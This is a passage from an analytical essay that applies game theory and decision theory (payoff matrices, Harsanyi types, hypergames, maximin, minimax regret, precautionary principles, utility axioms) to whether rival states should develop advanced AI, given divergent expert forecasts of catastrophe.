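The gap narrows when the question covers a longer period and a broader set of harms. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance, and the median sceptic 1 percent, to an event that kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. So part of the dispute is about when the harm will come. That part still matters to a government that cares mainly about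 this century or has to decide this year whether to develop AI.

These forecasts are more than three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but the field is still divided in more recent writing. The 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues used in May 2026 comes from a survey in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. Ten percent is also the risk threshold in the LessWrong example, so the researchers would split almost evenly over whether a player with those payoffs should develop if its rival refrains. Roussel and colleagues also cite 2025 polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling is weaker evidence about forecasts, since someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50.

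Some apparent disputes about probability may instead be about definitions or moral values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast discussed AI risk, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In a matrix, the factual and causal premises would mostly affect *p*, and the moral ones would affect *D*.

### One sceptic is enough

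Take that example again, with *W* at 1, *L* at −1 and *D* at −9. Suppose state A believes the sceptics' forecast of 0.12 percent and state B the concerned group's 20 percent, and each knows what the other believes. (Using these forecasts as *p* is a simplification, because they cover every way AI might develop this century, including cautious ones.) In the table, each state's payoffs follow from its own forecast:

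| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −1.01, −1 |
| **A develops** | 0.99, −2.6 | −0.01, −1.8 |

Developing is dominant for A, which gains about 1 from it whatever B does. B would rather refrain if A did, since developing alone is worth −1 to it. But B knows that A will develop, and in that case developing yields −1.8 for B and refraining −2.6. A's optimism therefore leads B to join a race that B thinks has a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe.

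The disagreement has this effect because the threshold lies between the two forecasts. If catastrophe were only three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 25 percent, and developing would be dominant for B as well. If it were a thousand times as bad, the threshold would be about 0.1 percent, and both states would be in a Stag Hunt. The dispute changes the game only if catastrophe is between 4 and about 830 times as bad as winning is good.

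This is why people with very different forecasts can still agree on what to do. One sceptic in the study said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as for a 25 percent chance. In the matrix, that position is reasonable for someone who thinks such a loss is more than 99 times as bad as winning is good.

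If A's values stay as they are in the table, B could try to persuade A to hold back, but the evidence would have to be very strong. A player's odds of a catastrophe are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Evidence multiplies those odds by how much likelier the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A's odds are about 1 to 832 and the threshold is 1 to 9, so the evidence would have to be about 92 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. Much weaker evidence could persuade B that developing is worthwhile in its own right. B's odds are 1 to 4, so evidence just over twice as likely if AI is safe would push B below the threshold.

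Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what a highly informative question would look like for each group. A concerned person with a forecast of 25 percent would lower it to 6.2 percent if the answer came out one way, which has a 20 percent chance, and raise it to 29.7 percent otherwise. A sceptic with a forecast of 1 percent would move to 3.37 or 0.41 percent, depending on the answer. If the threshold between a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma is 10 percent, the drop to 6.2 percent might turn the concerned person's Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The sceptic is in a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the answer.

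B may find it easier to compensate A for refraining than to persuade it of the risk. Suppose B can check what A does and offers it something worth 1.1, perhaps a trade concession, if it refrains. Refraining is then dominant for A. B's best response is to refrain too, which gives B a payoff of −1.1 after the compensation, instead of −1.8. Both states are better off by their own estimates, without having to agree about the risk. But A now has a reason to exaggerate how safe it thinks AI is, because B wouldn't need to compensate a state that was going to refrain anyway.

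A verified ban might also work without a payment, because A slightly prefers mutual restraint, worth 0, to a race worth −0.01. But this depends on one side's gain in the race being the other's loss. If *L* is −0.5, A expects to gain about 0.24 from a race between the two and would have no reason to sign.

### What averaging does

Someone who wants a single matrix might be tempted to average the two forecasts. The arithmetic mean (add them and divide by two) is 10.06 percent. The geometric mean (multiply them and take the square root) is about 1.5 percent. They fall on opposite sides of the threshold:

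| Forecast used for both players | *p* | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1.01 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Geometric mean | 1.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 | −1.12 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | −0.01 | −0.91 | −1.80 | Stag Hunt |
| Concerned group | 20% | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag Hunt |

Either mean can be defended. The arithmetic mean is what you would believe if you thought the two groups equally likely to be right. The geometric mean treats a tenfold difference as equally important wherever it occurs, so going from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as going from 1 to 10. The geometric mean also responds much more to a confident sceptic. If the sceptics had said 0.0012 percent, a hundred times less, it would have dropped to about 0.15 percent. The arithmetic mean would have stayed just above 10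 percent, because the other group's 20 percent contributes 10 points however low the sceptics go.

The Stag Hunt in the third row is very fragile. A player gains less than 0.01 by refraining alongside its rival and loses about 0.9 by refraining alone, so it should refrain only if it is more than 99 percent sure that its rival will too. The game also becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if the modeller gives the sceptics 51 percent of the weight instead of 50, which lowers the mean to 9.9 percent, and I doubt anyone could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

 

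Neither player believes either mean, so both matrices lead to the wrong remedy for A and B. The arithmetic mean implies that inspections could be enough, but A would develop even if it trusted B completely. The geometric mean implies that both states need a penalty, but only A does. A penalty slightly above 1 would make A refrain, and B would refrain too once it knew about the penalty.

Averaging makes more sense inside one government. If half of a president's advisers say 20 percent and half say 0.12 percent, the president has to settle on some number, and that number is then a player's belief. By contrast, the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues assign to both states may not match what either government believes.

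### Guessing the other side's forecast

So far A and B have known each other's forecasts, but real governments have to guess. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs or beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse such games in the late 1960s. He treated each player as one of several possible types, which differ in what they want or believe. The types are drawn at random, each player sees only its own, and each chooses the best response to the mix of types it might be facing.

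Suppose there are two types of state, a sceptical one that puts the risk at 0.12 percent and a concerned one that puts it at 20 percent. The sceptical type always develops. The concerned type, as before, needs to be more than 44 percent sure that its rival will refrain. Even if it trusts every concerned rival to refrain, it should develop if it thinks the rival is more than 56 percent likely to be sceptical. Two concerned states can therefore race each other even though both think the race is a mistake and neither has made an error in reasoning.

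A player's choice can also depend on what it thinks the other player believes about it. B might think A is probably concerned, but still develop because it suspects that A thinks B is a sceptic. B would then expect A to develop out of caution, and B's best response would be to develop too.

Harsanyi's method usually comes with a further assumption, the common prior, which means that the players would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before they received any private information. They therefore disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share a prior cannot disagree if their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on). *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses this result, but calls the assumption of identical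 priors problematic and adds that it may be hard to make people's honest estimates common knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants came closer to Aumann's conditions than governments are likely to. They shared their forecasts and reasons for eight weeks, yet the concerned group's probability of catastrophe was still 167 times the sceptics'. They may not have been perfectly rational, or may have doubted each other's rationality. But a belief that the world usually changes slowly, or that smarter species tend to displace others, looks very much like a prior. Sharing evidence doesn't remove a difference in priors. If both groups agree on how strongly a piece of evidence points to catastrophe, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the concerned group's odds remain about 208 times the sceptics'.

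Without a common prior, A has no reason to treat B's fear as a sign that B knows something, and can think B is wrong. This makes the problem in the paper's title worse. When any one of several parties can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose developing is a mistake, and each developer has an independent 20 percent chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 36 percent with two developers and 67 percent with five.

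The paper argues that sufficiently rational parties could correct for this without talking to each other. It compares them to bidders at an auction, who should bid less once they realize that the winner is probably whoever overestimated the prize the most. A developer would similarly ask whether it is going ahead only because it is the most optimistic. It would have to admit that its optimism might be an error, which a state that dismisses everyone else's forecast is unlikely to do.

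### Different games in different heads

Players may also be wrong, without suspecting it, about which game the other is playing. Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in the 1970s to describe this. A hypergame contains one game for each player, which shows the situation as that player sees it. Each player chooses sensibly within its own game, and the outcome depends on how the choices combine.

Suppose A's forecast is 0.12 percent, B's is 20 percent, and each assumes that the other shares its forecast. A sees a Prisoner's Dilemma and develops, expecting B to develop too. B sees a Stag Hunt and refrains, expecting A to refrain too. B gets −2.6, its worst outcome, while A does better than it expected. This result is not an equilibrium in the game either player thought it was playing, and B will probably develop at the next opportunity.

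The opposite mistake is to take a like-minded rival for an opponent. The psychologist Scott Plous thought the United States and the Soviet Union had made this mistake in the nuclear arms race, which researchers had usually modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) tested that model against survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both sides' public declarations. He concluded that each side perceived a different payoff matrix and that neither matched the real payoffs, a situation he called a perceptual dilemma.

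Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gave three conditions for a perceptual dilemma: both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to any other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. The first two conditions fit a Stag Hunt. The third means that each side thinks its opponent has the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma player. He asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, and again found that a perceptual dilemma fitted better. He acknowledged that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War.

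In the AI example, this happens if both states forecast 20 percent but each is convinced that the other forecasts 12 percent. Both develop and get −1.8, when they could have had 0. Each then sees the other develop, which seems to confirm its belief, because a rival that develops out of fear looks the same from outside as one that develops out of confidence.

The evidence has weak points. Politicians have good reasons to tell a researcher that they prefer disarmament, and stand-ins for the Soviet elite could only supply an informed guess. Australian and Israeli legislators could report how the superpowers looked to outsiders but had no special knowledge of what the leaders wanted. In another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, respondents more often saw a Prisoner's Dilemma than a perceptual dilemma.

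The distinction still matters, because a perceptual dilemma should be easier to escape. In an experiment, Plous (1987) placed subjects in one dilemma or the other and varied how their opponent behaved. When the opponent kept to the status quo, subjects stayed competitive in both. When the opponent made a series of disarmament initiatives, cooperation rose significantly more in the perceptual dilemma. This is expected from the payoffs, since a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can exploit an opponent who disarms, while a player in a perceptual dilemma learns that its fear was mistaken and can disarm, as it wanted to all along. Plous recommended that governments try a clear series of such initiatives with a time limit, which also caps the loss if the other side turns out to be hostile.

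### What the pacing statements reveal

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

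If these leaders mean what they say, they would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. That rules out Deadlock, but players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt, Chicken or Harmony share this preference. Telling these games apart requires knowing what each company would do if its rivals had already slowed down. It would speed up in a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, and hold back in a Stag Hunt or Harmony. An offer to slow down first would be much more informative than a call for everyone to slow down together, which leaves this question open.

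Even an explicit promise to refrain may reveal little, because every type of state has a reason to make it, whether or not it intends to keep it. A concerned state that has secretly decided to develop expects −1 if its rival refrains and −1.8 if its rival develops, so it benefits if its promise persuades the rival to refrain. The sceptical state benefits even more from being believed, since it expects 0.99 from developing if its rival refrains and −0.01 if its rival develops.

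Companies may also favour pacing for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics suspect government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. A leading company could welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead, and a trailing one could welcome the time to catch up. Neither motive shows that a company is lying about the danger, but both make it harder to infer the company's forecast from its statements.

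Much of what Washington had heard before this suggested the opposite. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements and white papers. One advertisement told President Trump that America "must win the AI war". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Sincere or not, such claims can change a government's choice without changing its view of the danger. If officials who put the danger at 20 percent raise their estimate that China is a determined racer from 50 to 60 percent, they pass the 56 percent threshold and should develop.

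Governments' statements are also hard to interpret. The American AI Action Plan of 2025, which Lawfare quotes, begins by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, then says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. This suggests that the government places a high value on winning, but not how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, or whether it would refrain if China did. Setting standards is also a commercial prize that countries compete for with ordinary technologies. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, and he warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding could be far worse than the threat. In Plous's terms, a Chinese official who hears talk of dominance has some reason to conclude that the United States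 would most like to develop alone, even if American officials only mean to sound resolute.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a rival's beliefs than pledges are. Suppose a concerned state thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to be sceptical. If sceptical and concerned rivals are equally likely to make a pledge, hearing one leaves the estimate at 70 percent. Now suppose the rival halts a large training run or admits inspectors over the objections of its own military. If 80 percent of concerned rivals would do this and only 20 percent of sceptical ones would, the estimate falls to 37 percent, which is low enough for the concerned state to refrain if it trusts a concerned rival to do the same. Outsiders also have to be able to see that the sacrifice is real, because a company can halt one training run in public and continue another in secret.

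## Choosing when no probability is agreed

A single government can be as divided as two rivals. Suppose some of a president's advisers expect advanced AI to be safe, others expect a catastrophe, and the president sees no trustworthy way to weigh the two camps and thinks an average of their forecasts would be meaningless. Decision theorists call this situation uncertainty, because the president knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. They use the term risk when a player knows both.

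To keep things simple at first, assume that the rival has already refrained. The payoffs come from the LessWrong example, in which winning is worth 1 and catastrophe −9:

| | Benign forecast | Catastrophic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | 1 | −9 |
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 |

Under the benign forecast developing is safe, and under the catastrophic forecast it always ends in disaster.

### Three rules for one table

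The earlier matrices use expected value, which favours developing AI if *p*, here the probability that the catastrophic forecast is right, is below the risk threshold of 10 percent. A president who has no value for *p* cannot use this rule to decide.

One way around this is to give every forecast equal weight when nothing favours one over another. Developing is then worth −4, so the president refrains. But the answer depends on how the advisers group themselves. Suppose the optimists split into ten camps that disagree about which industries AI will transform, and each camp counts as a separate forecast. Nobody has changed their mind about the danger, but the catastrophic forecast now gets a weight of one eleventh, developing is worth about 0.09, and the president develops.

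Maximin needs no probabilities. The player looks at the worst case for each choice and picks the choice whose worst case is best. Developing can yield −9 and refraining never yields less than 0, so the president refrains.

Minimax regret also needs no weights. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in hindsight. If the benign forecast is right, the best choice yields 1, so refraining has a regret of 1. If the catastrophic forecast is right, the best choice yields 0, so developing has a regret of 9.

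| Regret | Benign forecast | Catastrophic forecast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **Refrain** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The player picks the choice with the smaller figure in the last column, which is again to refrain.

### Changing one number at a time

If winning is worth 20 instead of 1, the largest regret from refraining rises to 20, while the largest regret from developing is still 9. A president who minimises regret would then develop AI. One who uses maximin would still refrain, even if winning were worth a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this can seem excessive, using an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other 15 or 5, depending on the circumstances. Maximin selects the first option even if the player is 99 percent sure of the circumstances in which the second yields 15.

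Minimax regret can bring back the averaging that the president rejected. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) discusses a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat aggressively, and who knows only that the chance of illness lies between two figures. A doctor who uses minimax regret acts as if the chance were halfway between them. Similarly, with the payoffs in the first table, a president who uses minimax regret would act on the arithmetic mean of the sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts, and would refrain by a narrow margin.

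Now suppose that the rival is certain to develop and that a second developer adds no risk. Winning is worth 1 again and losing −1, so developing under the benign forecast gives an even chance of either:

| Rival develops | Benign forecast | Catastrophic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | 0 | −9 |
| **Refrain** | −1 | −9 |

The worst case is −9 for both choices, so maximin no longer favours refraining. If the president breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, developing is the better choice. Minimax regret also favours developing, since the maximum regret is 1 for refraining and 0 for developing.

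Maximin ranks developing and refraining equally if the rival might develop, because catastrophe could then follow whatever the president does. Minimax regret instead favours refraining, as long as the rival might also refrain, however unlikely that seems. If the rival does refrain and the catastrophic forecast is right, developing has a regret of 9, while refraining never has a regret above 1.

Maximin and minimax regret also disagree if each system adds its own danger. In the earlier catastrophic forecast, each system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, so if the rival develops, developing is worth −3.24 and refraining is worth −2.6. Maximin favours refraining because developing makes the worst case worse. Minimax regret favours developing because refraining has a regret of 1 if the benign forecast is right, while developing has a regret of only 0.64 if the catastrophic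 one is right.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same conflict in an example about a dying lake, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but the lake might also recover by itself or die anyway, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12, while treatment could end in a dead lake and harmed animals, at −17. Minimax regret favours treatment, because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson regards maximin as the more precautionary rule. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

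### A ranking and a list

Maximin has a practical advantage when one outcome is extinction, because it requires only a ranking of the outcomes. The president would still refrain if the −9 were replaced with −9 million or with the word "extinction". Minimax regret requires a number, because the president has to compare how bad the catastrophe would be with how good the benefit would be.

This advantage disappears if the forecasts contain probabilities. Suppose the pessimistic advisers put the risk at 20 percent. Under their forecast, developing is worth −1 if catastrophe is worth −9, but 0.2 if catastrophe is worth −3, so the president needs a number for catastrophe to tell whether developing is worse than refraining. The president could ignore the forecasts and compare only the possible outcomes, but would then treat a risk of 0.12 percent the same as a risk of 20 percent, because catastrophe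 is possible in both cases.

Maximin also makes everything depend on which forecasts are on the list. Add one in which refraining ends in disaster, perhaps because a rival builds superintelligence in secret and takes over, or because a pandemic strikes that advanced AI could have stopped:

| | Benign | Catastrophic | Refraining is disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 | −20 |

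The worst case for refraining is now −20, so maximin favours developing. Minimax regret also favours developing, because refraining has a regret of 21 in the last column. If the new disaster is worth −5 instead, both rules favour refraining. Maximin still requires only a ranking of the outcomes, but the president now has to decide which of two disasters is worse.

Adding a very unlikely forecast barely changes an expected-value calculation. At a probability of 0.1 percent, a disaster of −20 raises the risk threshold only from 10 to 10.2 percent. Under maximin, a forecast's probability makes no difference once the forecast is on the list.

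A player who uses maximin needs a reason to exclude some imagined disasters, since people can imagine one following from almost any choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. He argued that every action carries some possible risk, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids both regulating and not regulating. Defenders reply that the principle concerns only severe and plausible harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined cases that critics call excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. Most of the rules they did impose were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on saccharin. A halt to advanced AI would be a much larger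 step, so these cases provide little evidence about its downsides.

Another way to shorten the list is to demand proof only from those who want to act. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper about genetically modified organisms, holds that nobody should take an action suspected of causing severe public harm unless science makes it near-certain that the action is safe. In the last table, this rule would block developing by treating refraining as the default, without showing that refraining is safe.

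Dominitz and Manski propose letting a forecast be only partly on the list. The player gives each forecast a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 and multiplies the regrets under that forecast by it. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. In the original two-forecast table, if the benign forecast has full membership and the catastrophic one only 0.1, the weighted regret of developing falls from 9 to 0.9, which is less than the 1 from refraining, so the president develops. Under maximin, the same weighting doesn't change the choice, because even a membership of 0.001 gives developing a worst case of −0.009, below the 0 from refraining. A president who cannot supply a probability may also be unable to supply a degree of membership. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers find the concept useful.

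They also allow for possibilities that nobody has listed. The player cannot know the payoffs in these cases but may be willing to set limits on them. Take the version in which winning is worth 20, where the listed forecasts favour developing. Suppose the president thinks that in an unlisted case refraining would be at least as good as developing and up to 50 better, and gives such cases a membership of 0.5. The weighted regret is then 25 for developing and 20 for refraining, so the president refrains. On this account, precaution depends on assuming that the unpleasant surprises will come mostly from developing, which is reasonable if refraining means more years of a familiar world but less so if a rival may be building superintelligence in the meantime.

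### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Cold War strategists also faced a choice in which either option could lead to disaster. A superpower that kept its nuclear weapons risked nuclear war, while one that gave them up alone risked domination by the other, a less severe but more likely disaster. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka found problems with using either expected utility or maximin to make this choice. Nobody had reliable numbers for calculating expected utility, and maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, even when the option it favors makes some disaster far more likely.

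He proposed the disaster avoidance principle, which is to choose the option that makes a disaster of either kind less likely. He meant it for a player who regards both disasters as terrible and roughly comparable, and who knows which is worse and which is more probable, but not by how much. He used it to defend a minimal form of nuclear deterrence on utilitarian grounds.

If the rival has refrained and only developing risks disaster, Kavka's principle favours refraining. In Katzke and Futerman's example, developing brings a 10 percent chance of disaster and refraining a 20 percent chance, so the principle favours developing, even if losing control is somewhat worse than Chinese dominance. An expected-value calculation could favour refraining instead. If the 20 percent is purely a risk of Chinese dominance, counted as a loss of 1, and losing control is three times as bad, developing has an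 expected loss of 0.3 and refraining 0.2.

The principle works less well for AI than for deterrence, because people disagree about which choice is more likely to end in disaster. Suppose refraining brings a 5 percent chance of domination. The principle then favors developing AI for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 0.12 percent, and refraining for someone who puts it at 20 percent. Kavka doesn't require exact probabilities, but he does require a ranking of the two risks, and that ranking is one of the main things in dispute.

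The two disasters are also probably not comparable, since a dominated country might recover and an extinct species cannot. Views on this may depend on what people fear most. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) offered the "crude generalization" that opponents of nuclear weapons feared war more than they feared the Soviets, while supporters feared the Soviets more. He added that opponents often played down the Soviet threat, while supporters stressed it.

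### When maximin is reasonable

Few philosophers defend maximin as a rule for every choice. John Rawls suggested conditions under which it makes sense, and Stephen Gardiner turned them into what he called a core precautionary principle for problems such as climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the player must have little or no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what maximin guarantees, face unacceptable outcomes under the options that maximin rejects, and consider only realistic threats.

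The condition about probabilities is the easiest to defend, because forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ so widely. But the disagreement matters only if the risk threshold, the probability above which a player would refrain, lies between the forecasts. A player who thinks catastrophe bad enough can accept the sceptics' forecast and still refrain on ordinary expected-value grounds. Stefánsson argues in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response depends partly on how severe the uncertainty is, and in particular on whether a player has numerical probabilities, can only say which outcomes are likelier, or cannot say even that.

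Better forecasts might not end the case for pessimism, though. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for it. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if uncertain probabilities were unfavourable, and risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes. If everyone came to agree that *p* is 5 percent, developing would be worth 0.5 on average in the two-forecast table. A player who had refrained only because of ambiguity would then develop, but one who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might still refrain.

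It is harder to settle whether the gains matter little. ITIF and many AI companies expect very large benefits, and someone who is ill may want them even if other people are already comfortable. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) uses slowing AI research as an example of a choice that might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements to millions of lives.

However, delaying AI sacrifices less than giving it up for good. Suppose the president can wait until researchers discover which forecast is right and then develop only if it is safe, and that the delay reduces the benefit from 1 to 0.9. Waiting is then worth 0.9 under the benign forecast and 0 under the catastrophic one. It has a higher expected payoff than developing now if *p* is above about 1.1 percent, whereas refraining forever is justified only above 10 percent. Economists call the value of keeping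 a choice open option value, and it gives even a player with no special aversion to risk a reason for caution. But waiting helps only if researchers find out which forecast is right, and the forecasting study gave little reason to expect that by 2030. A country that falls behind while it waits may also be unable to recover the options it had.

The other losses from restraint depend on what the rival does. Catastrophe is clearly unacceptable, but Rawls and Gardiner also require the outcome that maximin guarantees to be acceptable. If both states refrain under an agreement that each can verify, they keep roughly the world they have. A state that refrains alone has no such guarantee, since its rival may dominate it or cause the catastrophe anyway. The argument for maximin is therefore much weaker for one state's decision, which the matrix represents, than for a joint decision.

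People also disagree about which threats are realistic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle of international law to AI. It concludes that the threat to humanity could in theory require precautionary regulation because the science is unsettled, and criticises opponents for using the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for regulation. The sceptics in the forecasting study had a median above zero, so they did not dismiss the threat completely. But a test of realism loose enough to accept a theoretical argument about superintelligence probably also has to accept Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship, so the third column stays in the table.

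### The case for keeping expected value

Some critics think these conditions make maximin unnecessary. The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that whenever Gardiner's principle applies, a player can reach the same answer by giving every outcome equal weight and maximising expected utility, a method that also works in other cases. In the two-forecast table, equal weights do favour refraining. Hansson's work suggests the reply that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance creates an illusion of control. The result can also be arbitrary, as in the example of the president whose optimistic advisers split into ten camps.

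Other critics think that precautionary rules conflict with ordinary good sense. Under one formal version, a player must reject whichever option is more likely to lead to catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. For example, two AI policies might each carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, but one has a 90 percent chance of producing new medicines and a 9 percent chance of stagnation, while the other has those chances reversed. The rule allows either policy, although the one that probably produces medicines is obviously better. Stewart proves that this kind of conflict remains even if the player cannot compare every probability or value, which undercuts the defence that precaution is meant for exactly those cases.

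Letting other benefits break ties would resolve this example, but not cases where the risks differ slightly. A player who follows the rule strictly would have to give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves results showing how hard it is to combine two versions of the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. Kavka's principle has the same weakness unless a player applies it only when the two probabilities differ substantially.

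Expected-utility theorists can also justify caution without a special rule, because the worse a catastrophe would be, the lower the probability at which caution is justified. Broome (2013) argues in *A small chance of disaster* that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision about climate change, but that finding out whether it is requires a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

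## Putting a number on extinction

The LessWrong example scores a safe win at 1 and catastrophe at −9. In the standard theory of payoffs, these numbers have a narrower meaning than how good or bad the two outcomes are.

### What "nine times as bad" means

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out that theory in the 1940s, showing how to turn a person's choices among gambles into numbers. Suppose a leader can choose a world in which nobody develops advanced AI, or take a gamble that ends in either a safe win or a catastrophe. If catastrophe is very unlikely, the leader gambles, and if it is nearly certain, the leader declines. The leader's risk threshold is the probability of catastrophe, say 10 percent, at which neither choice is better.

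The payoffs must then make the gamble worth as much as the sure thing. If "nobody develops" is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *D* = 0, so *D* is −9. For a leader with a threshold of 5 percent, *D* would be −19.

Numbers like these exist for anyone whose choices obey four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
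- Independence: if the person prefers one gamble to another, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both doesn't reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding 9 to every payoff in the example and then dividing by 10 leaves a safe win at 1, but moves "nobody develops" from 0 to 0.9 and catastrophe from −9 to 0. Every choice stays the same, so a catastrophe worth 0 can be just as bad as one worth −9. The drop from "nobody develops" to catastrophe is still nine times the rise to a safe win.

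Saying that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good is therefore the same as saying that one would accept a risk of up to 10 percent in order to win. Someone who uses that ratio to argue that a state should develop because the risk is 5 percent has assumed this tolerance for risk, which the matrix cannot justify. A modeller who wanted the opposite answer could get it by writing −20 instead of −9.

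The theory can still show what that tolerance implies elsewhere, such as how far a leader has to trust the rival before refraining. It can also reveal inconsistencies. Someone who says extinction is a million times as bad as winning is good, but would accept a 1 percent risk of extinction, has to give up one of those positions.

A modeller who defends the −9 by counting the lives lost needs a separate argument that people should gamble in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The theory doesn't imply that twice as many deaths make an outcome twice as bad.

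### A preference nobody can test

People often find out how they feel about a gamble by taking it. Someone who thinks a 90 percent chance of winning $10 makes up for a 10 percent chance of losing $90 can play a hundred times and change their mind. Nobody can do this with extinction, because only people who won the gamble would survive to report on it, and they might take their survival as evidence that the gamble was wise.

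Experiments don't help much either, because an experimenter can't impose a loss of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests AI models in a race between imaginary companies. If the leading company's risky development fails, it loses everything it earned in the race, but its total can't fall below zero, and companies that finish behind keep their earnings. Such a game can show how players weigh speed against a private setback, but not against everyone's death.

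That leaves what people say about an imaginary choice. I doubt many people could tell whether their true limit was 5 percent or 10, yet an answer of 5 percent makes *D* −19 and an answer of 10 percent makes it −9. If the forecast is 7 percent, the LessWrong game is a Stag Hunt when *D* is −19 and a Prisoner's Dilemma when *D* is −9.

### An infinite loss

Some people feel that no finite number is bad enough for extinction. If *D* is minus infinity, developing has an expected payoff of minus infinity whenever *p* is above zero, so no prize could justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk.

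Refraining usually carries some risk too. With an infinite *D*, the only cell of the LessWrong matrix with a finite payoff is the one where both states refrain. If a state thinks its rival is 99 percent likely to refrain, refraining still leaves a 1 percent chance of a payoff of minus infinity, so its expected payoff is also minus infinity. Developing has the same expected payoff, so the matrix can't be used to choose between them unless the state is certain that its rival will refrain. Even then, a pandemic or an asteroid might cause extinction.

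The same problem arises in Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a rational person should "wager for God", meaning live in a way that fosters belief. The reward for doing so is infinite if God exists, so any positive probability that God exists makes the expected payoff infinite, while wagering against God has only a finite expected payoff.

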